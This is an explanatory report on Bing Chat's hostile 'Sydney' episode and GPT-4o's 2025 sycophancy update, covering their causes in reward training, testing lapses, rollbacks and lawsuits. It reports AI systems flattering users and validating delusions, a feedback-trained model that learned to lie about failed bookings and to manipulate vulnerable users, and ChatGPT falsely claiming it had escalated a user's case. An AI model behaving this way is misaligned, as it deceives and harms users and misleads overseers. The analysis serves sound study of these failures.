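Some users complained that Microsoft had "lobotomized" the chatbot, and many asked for longer chats. The following Tuesday, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day (My TechDecisions). The next week, according to its release notes, it introduced a choice of three tones: "Precise" for short answers closer to search results, "Creative" for longer and more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" in between. The notes also list changes to stop replies from appearing "defensive or adversarial", but without details of how they worked, so it is unclear whether the model had become better at telling its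 own words from the user's. By 1 June the limits were 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*).

### Repaired, or harder to reach?

The February measures mostly made the fault harder to trigger. Limiting the number of turns does not change a model that would threaten somebody on the twentieth, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss Sydney may still have the habits associated with that name. In an April account of its safety work, Microsoft still listed the turn limit as the measure against what it called "conversational drift" and said it was evaluating others.

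Bing Chat could still go wrong in a short chat. OnMSFT's *Bing Chat is still showing its 'rude personality' even with restrictions* (2023) describes a user who asked for help with a game controller in the spring. The chatbot gave instructions, added "I hope this helps, suckers", then quickly removed the comment and apologised. If this one user's report is accurate, the model could still produce such remarks, and a filter probably caught this one after the model had written it.

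The increase to 30 turns in June is better evidence of a real repair. That is twice the length at which Microsoft had said the trouble began, so the cap no longer prevented chats long enough to go wrong. By then the company must have been relying on something else, such as a better model, better instructions or better filters. But Parakhin wrote in September that nobody reached 30 turns and that the limit now served mostly to slow down automated programs (Search Engine Roundtable, 2023). If few people were holding long chats, an absence of complaints would be weak evidence that such chats had become safe. Replaying the February conversations with the limit switched off would have been a more direct test.

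Sydney was also hard to erase. Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing, told the Associated Press in launch week that there had not been time to remove the old prototype's name from the system, according to an interview quoted by readers of cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter. Press coverage then spread the persona across the web, where Bing's own searches could find it and later models would train on it. A commenter on LessWrong predicted this in 2023, and in 2024 another comment reported Sydney-like personas in Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The link between these personas and the original transcripts is only conjecture, but if it exists, no turn limit could have prevented it.

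### Testing in the open

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that soon posted racist and sexist messages, and took it offline within 24 hours. In 2023 it kept Bing Chat running and defended the release as the right way to find faults. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, the post that raised the limits to 6 and 60, argued that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate chats, and that the preview existed to find them. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that these things would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

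There is a good statistical argument for this. Suppose a fault appears in one chat out of 10,000. If a hundred employees hold twenty chats each, together they have less than a one-in-five chance of seeing it. A million users with one chat each would see it about a hundred times.

Before release, Microsoft's red teams (experts who try to make a system misbehave) had also attacked both the model and the finished product. The company also developed a program that played the user in simulated chats, using expert-written templates for conversations that might turn harmful. But Parakhin said his team had concentrated on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI), and that this kind of failure came as a surprise.

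Still, Scott's word "impossible" is too strong. Anyone can type fifteen questions in an afternoon, and a program that simulates users can do it thousands of times. Microsoft said that internal testing would not "typically" find these chats, but that describes how the company tested, not the limits of testing. The Indian trial weakens the defence further, because real users complained during it, so Microsoft had the evidence it needed from open testing but failed to read it.

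Critics also objected that this approach makes the public the test subjects. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru told CBS News that drug companies must run clinical trials and disclose side effects before selling a drug, while much of what the technology industry builds faces no such requirement. The Bing testers had, however, joined a waiting list for a product labelled a preview, and the list limited how many people a fault could reach. But Matsakis points out that Microsoft did not at first disclose the Indian test or what it had learned there, so people who signed up could not have known about the complaints. On 22 February, five days after imposing the cap, Microsoft extended the preview to its phone apps.

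## How did user ratings make GPT-4o a flatterer, and why did testing miss it?

Users who received Bing Chat's worst replies complained about them. Two years later, OpenAI had a harder problem with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because many users liked replies that were bad for them. OpenAI released an update to the model over 24 and 25 April 2025. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

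Over the weekend, users posted many examples of ChatGPT's overexcited praise on social media, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who jokingly pitched a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

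Users shared the most striking screenshots, and some wrote prompts to provoke the model, so the examples don't show how common such replies were. But OpenAI accepted that the fault was real. According to its postmortem of 2 May, the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

It is less clear when the fault began. *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported complaints on 22 April, two days before the update, that a version released on 27 March was too eager to please. On 25 April, Altman agreed with a user who said the model had been "very yes-man like lately", according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). The rollout finished only that day, so "lately" may well have referred to the March version. The April update probably made an existing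 fault much worse.

### Several improvements at once

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to the training process separately, then combines them in one new model. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy once they were combined.

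One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had good reason to add it, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the company believed that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

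Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for years. OpenAI seems to have used them in some form, because its first, shorter explanation of the episode described thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. In April, it apparently added a separate reward based on them. The company also blamed itself there for focusing too much on short-term feedback. A user rates an answer seconds after reading it and may not discover for weeks that the advice was bad.

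Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, at first gave a different cause. On 28 April he wrote that the company had launched the model with a system message that had unintended effects and had since found an "antidote", according to VentureBeat (2025). The new prompt reduced the flattery, but that doesn't show that the old one caused it, because a prompt can also suppress behaviour that came from training. OpenAI later replaced the whole model, which suggests that its staff did not think the prompt was the main problem.

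OpenAI could best settle the cause with an ablation, retraining the April model without the ratings signal, then without the memory changes, and so on, and measuring sycophancy in each version. Its postmortem describes no such test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer diagnosis than OpenAI did. They report that teams reviewed the ingredients of the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That agrees with the postmortem, but if the March version was already flattering people before OpenAI added the new signal, something else in its training must also have contributed.

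### How a small change in weights can have a large effect

It may seem strange that a few modest adjustments could change a model's personality so much. The following numbers are invented to show how this can happen, and OpenAI has not published its real ones. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings carry a share $w$ of the total weight, the combined rewards are

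$$r_{\text{candid}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w = 0.8 - 0.4w$$

$$r_{\text{flattering}} = 0.5(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w.$$

The two are equal when $w = 0.375$. Above that, the flattering answer earns more.

Training does not simply switch the model to whichever answer scores higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually reward the model for high-scoring answers and penalise it for moving far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the model that would result if this training worked perfectly:

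$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. In this example, $\beta$ is 20, which is the same as dividing each reward by 0.05, and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer.

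| Weight on user ratings | Reward for candid answer | Reward for flattering answer | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 88% |

Raising the weight on ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 changes each reward by only 0.08, but the share of flattering answers rises from about 23% to 88%, because an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

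By the same arithmetic, changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose ratings start with a weight of 0.15, at which 3% of answers are flattering, and each of three changes moves another 0.1 of the weight away from the primary reward. Any one change alone raises the share of flattering answers to 12%, which testers might miss or accept, but all three together raise it to 77%.

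The starting model matters too. If it gave the flattering answer only a tenth of the time, a weight of 0.5 on ratings would raise that share to 45% instead of 88%. Shapira and colleagues prove that training hardly changes the answers to a question when the starting model almost always answers it the same way. Training is therefore more likely to push a model into praising a doubtful business plan than into agreeing that Paris is in Spain. Real training only approximates the formula, so the formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

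### What researchers had already found

The example assumes that people rate flattering answers higher. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had tested this a year and a half before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) first examined five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument or poem when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

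To find out whether human feedback was partly responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's training data, where paid workers had chosen the more helpful response in each pair. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. A single feature changed the chance that workers preferred a response by up to about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Workers also preferred truthful responses, so a response that was both true and agreeable did best.

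Training can magnify even a six-point preference. In the most common method, developers turn people's choices into rewards so that the difference between two responses' rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If people choose the agreeable response 56% of the time, the difference is $\ln(56/44)$, or about 0.24. With $\beta = 10$, a model that initially gave each response half the time would then give the agreeable one 92% of the time.

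Sharma and colleagues also examined the preference model used to train Claude 2. A preference model learns to predict which response people would choose, and developers use its predictions as rewards. The team wrote prompts stating 266 misconceptions and compared the model's scores for responses that agreed with the user and responses that corrected them. The model scored the agreeing response above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately hard because the researchers had selected each agreeing response as the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary flattery would probably have scored lower.

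The researchers' evidence also points to causes other than human feedback. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed. Some kinds of sycophancy then increased during reinforcement learning, but other kinds decreased when the researchers instead used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses.

Those ratings came from paid workers, whereas ChatGPT users rate answers about their own plans and beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake that the answer should correct. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do come from the person who wrote the prompt.

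Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training directly on users' ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small Meta model that had already had safety training and retrained it several times on ratings from other language models, which played the users. In one setting, users described a temptation such as drugs or violence and rewarded the chatbot for supporting it, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

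This result is unsurprising, because the researchers had designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They then repeated the temptation experiment with a group in which only 2% of users would reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before the training.

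The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

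The experiments didn't involve real users, so they could show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would. They also predicted a subtler fault than the one that appeared in GPT-4o. The April version flattered even people who were plainly joking, which is why so many people noticed. If it had flattered only the most suggestible 2% of users, there might have been no such public outcry.

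### What later studies add

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes the closest real-world parallel to the weighting example. The team trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users could attach to a message. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 and 0.3), and tested all three on the public.

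The version with the middle weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no reward for them, and the version with the highest weight received 28% more. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the 28% increase amounted to roughly 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

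The chatbot also learned to say goodbye, because users often give a heart to a friendly closing message. In the version that gave hearts the most weight, some replies said "bye" turn after turn while the user was still talking. Staff found almost the opposite fault in the April version of GPT-4o, which seemed too eager to keep conversations going. Training on users' reactions can therefore produce different personalities, because it strengthens whatever tends to accompany the reaction, and developers may not know in advance what that is.

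Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on publicly available reward models. They added a user's mistaken belief to each question, generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and compared the average scores. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. Training on human preferences therefore doesn't have to produce flattery, and can teach candour where people reward it.

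Real thumbs ratings now provide evidence as well. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search Claude conversations for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort beliefs, most often because the chatbot validated what the user already thought. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up than average. People who leave ratings may differ from other users, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but we would expect this pattern if thumbs ratings reward harmful agreement. The researchers also found that a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes favoured such replies, so removing thumbs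 ratings from training would not be enough to prevent them.

In the newest study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) complicate this explanation by pointing out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. They graded responses in three large human preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. In the Anthropic data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare answers from different models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values. In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

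This weakens the simple claim that models learn flattery because people like it, but the results depended heavily on who was rating. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is probably the better guide to OpenAI's ratings, because its raters judge answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT's users do.

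Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of sycophancy. When developers use a language model as a judge and tell it to value qualities such as empathy, it can give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. In their experiment, this raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised it by about seven points on average across 14 models. The second result makes it more plausible that the memory changes in the April update contributed to the sycophancy, as OpenAI suspected.

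### How the update passed review

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and the company's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But no test in the release process measured it, so the offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of its checks before release.

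The A/B tests also looked good. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI tried a handful of candidate versions on some users. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

These results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the A/B tests counted the same kind of thumbs ratings that OpenAI had used in training. Meta's experience suggests that a reward model's scores can closely match live results. Across ten versions of its chatbot, the average score from the model that predicted hearts correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts in live tests, even though those versions had not been trained to earn hearts. Han and colleagues therefore recommended using the score to decide which models to release, but only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factuality and safety.

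Whether users return each day is measured separately from their ratings, but a flattering chatbot may do well on that measure too. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, introduced systematic usage tracking in 2023, and by April 2025 the rate of return had become an important measure of success. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but people also return to things that flatter them, and the rate of return doesn't show which reason brought them back.

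OpenAI did get a warning from its "vibe checks", in which some testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. It had to choose between their impressions and the numbers, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe a more specific objection. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the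 sycophancy.

Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but never recorded it as a formal test result. OpenAI looks better if the warning was vague, and employees on the team look better if it was clear, so both have a reason to slant their accounts. But the newspaper's version comes from several people, and even OpenAI agrees that its testers noticed something and that it released the update anyway.

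The decision was partly reasonable, since companies often can't hold back an update every time a colleague dislikes the tone, and measurements are usually a better guide than a few people's taste. The mistake was to treat the A/B test and the testers' concerns as evidence on the same question. The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, while the testers were judging whether it behaved as the Model Spec required. Including ten times as many users in the A/B test would have measured their approval more precisely, but it still wouldn't have shown whether the model met that standard.

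A test for sycophancy might have made the testers' concern harder to dismiss. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was working on such tests but had not finished them, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had published their test questions in 2023, including requests for feedback on poems and arguments that users said they had written. A model that praised the soggy cereal cafe would probably have done badly on those questions.

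## Did the rollback end GPT-4o's sycophancy?

OpenAI's rollback removed the worst of GPT-4o's flattery within a week but did not make the model candid. Some of the most serious harm that people attribute to its agreeableness happened before the April update or after OpenAI withdrew it.

### The repair

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Its staff watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals for the next two days, and by Sunday they were sure the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI thus made its first correction three days after the release began and replaced the model after five. It might have acted sooner, since Altman had agreed on Friday with a user who called the model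 a yes-man.

OpenAI changed the prompt first because it could get a new one to all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users while it was still preparing the slower rollback. Fortune (2025) reported that the old prompt had asked the model to match the user's tone and mood, while the new one told it to be direct and avoid flattery. OpenAI credited the edit with reducing much of the harm, but the company still needed the rollback because the edit hadn't changed the model.

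The rollback restored what OpenAI called "the previous GPT‑4o version", probably the March one, which users had already found too eager to please. If so, it removed only the sycophancy that the April update had added, and the earlier problem remained. It also came too late for people who had already acted on the April version's advice.

### Less flattering, but not cured

Tangermann's *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You're Quitting Your Job* describes a Reddit user who tested ChatGPT after the rollback with a plan to match people who had spare lids with people who had the right jars. ChatGPT told the user not to quit their job over it. When the user claimed to have resigned already, it urged them to ask for the job back. Tangermann's publication, Futurism, then ran its own tests, proposing a service that peels other people's oranges. ChatGPT called this "such a quirky and fun idea" and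 congratulated the tester on leaving work to pursue it. But when Futurism proposed that people mail in their piggy-bank coins to be shared out, ChatGPT sensibly warned about postage. These chats are too few to show how often ChatGPT flattered users, but they show that it could still be either candid or flattering about equally silly plans.

In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (8 May 2025), Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argued that OpenAI had missed the fault because it had not run the right tests. He doubted that a test alone would have been enough. Tangermann quotes his conclusion that the sycophancy problems were "far from fixed" and that OpenAI might even have over-corrected. Over-correction is a risk if developers measure only how often a model agrees. A model that contradicted its users at random would agree less often but would be no better at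 telling a good plan from a bad one.

The sycophancy extended beyond one update and one company. Researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford gave eight models, including GPT-4o, 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. According to Futurism, the models sided 42% of the time with posters whom human readers had judged to be in the wrong. The forum's readers are not an authority on ethics, but a model that judged each quarrel on its merits would probably not disagree with them so often in the user's favour.

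### Allan Brooks's three weeks

The best-documented case of harm after the rollback is Allan Brooks's. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation took 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. After about three weeks, Brooks stopped believing this with help from Google's Gemini chatbot.

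Adler obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission and analysed them in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and to warn the US National Security Agency about holes in the internet's security. It had also treated signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die.

OpenAI had finished the rollback before May, so the withdrawn update cannot explain this. The restored model was capable of sustained and dangerous agreement. But sycophancy may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can weaken in long chats, and this one was unusually long. Bing Chat had also gone wrong in long conversations, though it became hostile, while ChatGPT became more and more admiring. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes research by Jared Moore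 and colleagues, who see a common pattern in such "delusional spirals". A person offers a grandiose or paranoid idea, and the model affirms it and helps to build on it, without the pushback that a friend or therapist would give.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that somebody needed to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks asked whether that was true, it insisted that it was, and a few hours later it claimed that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". None of this had happened. ChatGPT could not request a review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the chat. Its assurances were so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wrote to ask the company whether it had added such a feature.

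Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. After an automated exchange, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it kept. He protested that his complaint was not about personality settings and asked for the case to be passed to the safety or legal team. Support replied that chatbots can make mistakes and suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down. Brooks wrote a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and still saw no sign that anyone who could act had read them.

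Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. He told Nolan that the company had classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that could detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

The case is strong evidence against the reliability claim. Microsoft had failed to act on a user's complaint from India before it launched Bing Chat, and OpenAI had both a complaint and a working detector. Adler accepts that support staff receive an enormous number of messages and that many of the staff are not equipped to help someone in crisis. That makes the detector more important, because software can scan every conversation and flag the few that a trained person should see. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved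 how the chatbot responds to people in distress and begun to encourage breaks in long sessions.

*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes a case similar to Brooks's, in which an accountant in New York came to believe in May, after weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, that he was living in a simulation. ChatGPT assured him he could step off a tall building without falling if he truly believed he could fly. The article also reports that in March, a month before the flattering update, a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about her son's "delusional breakdown". She said ChatGPT had told him to stop taking his medication and to stop listening to his parents.

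Police shot and killed Alex Taylor on 25 April, the day OpenAI finished releasing the update. Taylor, who had bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, had come to believe that month that he had met a conscious being inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed it. On the day he died, he told ChatGPT that he meant to provoke the police into shooting him. According to Nolan, the first replies seemed to encourage his anger, and then the safety filters took effect and ChatGPT urged him to seek help. He reportedly charged at the police with a knife before they shot him. It is unclear whether the new version made any difference, since he had already formed the belief.

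### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, nearly two weeks before the flattering update. In August his parents sued OpenAI and Altman for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in them, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their further argument that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve.

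No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against the company, including the Raines', so that they could share evidence-gathering and settle common legal questions (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*). The order on coordination also names Brooks's suit (Superior Court of California, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, in litigation that could last years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The coordinated cases are still at an early stage, since the court appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). A separate federal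 suit concerns the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. In April a judge declined to halt that suit while the state cases continue (Daily Journal, 2026).

State governments have also sued OpenAI, with Florida filing in June 2026 and eight more states in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits the same day. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents them, says that one suit concerns the death of a fifteen-year-old.

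The allegation of intent goes further than the known facts of the April update. OpenAI rewarded what users liked and trusted the results too much, which could be carelessness rather than a plan to make people dependent. Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide is also hard, because people in despair may turn to a chatbot as they might to a diary. The suits could still add to what the public knows by forcing OpenAI to disclose test results and internal warnings that its postmortems left out.

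### How many people are affected

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users sent messages showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. The essay *We Build Around It* converts this to about 560,000 people a week, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about 1.2 million people in each group.

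These figures count ChatGPT users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. In any group of 800 million people, some will have psychosis or think about suicide in a given week. Because these conditions are rare, small detection errors can also greatly distort the estimates. Suppose 0.02% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector also flagged 0.05% of everyone else by mistake. OpenAI would report 0.07%, and most of the people it counted would show no such signs.

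OpenAI announced at the same time that it had improved the chatbot's responses. A commentary from Santa Clara University pairs this announcement with Adler's earlier warning that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". The numbers may still be accurate, but this tendency means outsiders need to be able to check them, and at present they cannot.

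Clinical evidence is only beginning to appear. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. If that holds elsewhere, asking users about their medical history would miss most of the people at greatest risk, because they would have no diagnosis to report. Chatbots would have to respond well to people who, like Brooks, have no history of mental illness.

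### Did newer models do better?

The Princeton-led audit by Kirgis and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5, in the ChatGPT app in October 2025. In conversations with a simulated user, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. In one, where the user was absorbed in a vaccine conspiracy theory, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about it, wrote that the result looked like "a real internal leak", and suggested adding a fake official denial.

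The two models referred users to outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is much better for someone like Brooks, whose beliefs grew over weeks.

GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per turn, and it flattered the simulated user more often than it pushed back. In one conversation, the user kept sending messages while claiming to be in an ambulance and then in hospital, and GPT-5 went along with it. The numbers are rough, because the two human graders agreed only moderately and a 20-turn conversation is short compared with Brooks's. Those weaknesses probably can't explain a threefold difference, so OpenAI did make progress between the two models. Kirgis and colleagues note that this progress followed a period of lawsuits and public criticism, and they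 take it as evidence that a company's policy choices can change this behaviour.

A new generation of models may lose the progress against sycophancy made in the previous one. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the independent researcher Patrick Keough gave 350 prompts to eight versions of Google's Gemini from three generations. The prompts pressured the models in different ways, such as by demanding praise, falsely claiming expertise or asking them to approve of something unethical. Another model scored each of the 8,830 responses from 1 (neutral, or an appropriate refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic support for a false or harmful premise).

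Gemini 2.0 Flash had an average sycophancy score of 1.43, and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, two generations later, averaged 1.42, but sycophancy was much worse in between. When Keough gave the models no special instructions, the average rose from 1.90 in the 2.0 generation to 2.64 in the 2.5 generation. The larger, more capable 2.5 Pro was also more sycophantic than 2.5 Flash. Flattering responses from the newer generations were also more likely to be untruthful.

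The judge in this study was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which gave its own responses the best average of the eight. Keough checked the scores against a Chinese model, DeepSeek V3, which was more lenient, and against five human raters (Keough, three family members and one other person). The comparison between the best models therefore deserves little weight, and a gap of 0.01 would be meaningless even with a perfect judge. The regression in the 2.5 generation is better supported, because it appeared in all three of the judge's rounds of voting.

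Keough also found that adding a short instruction to put truth before agreement and challenge false premises cut the average score across all the models from 2.21 to 1.16. An elaborate procedure, which made the model identify the user's persona, check the facts and decide on a position before answering, reduced it only to 1.42. The short instruction did more than any change of model generation in the study, which makes OpenAI's Sunday-night edit look like more than a stopgap.

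Anthropic reported in 2026, as quoted by Willison, that Claude behaved sycophantically in 38% of its conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These subjects often have no agreed answer for the model to stick to, and users may care a great deal about being right. A test of factual questions would miss most of this sycophancy.

### What OpenAI promised

In its postmortem of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat faults in behaviour, including personality, deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and it did build such a test. In the system card for GPT-5, the safety report released with the model in August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored nearly three times better than GPT-4o for sycophancy.

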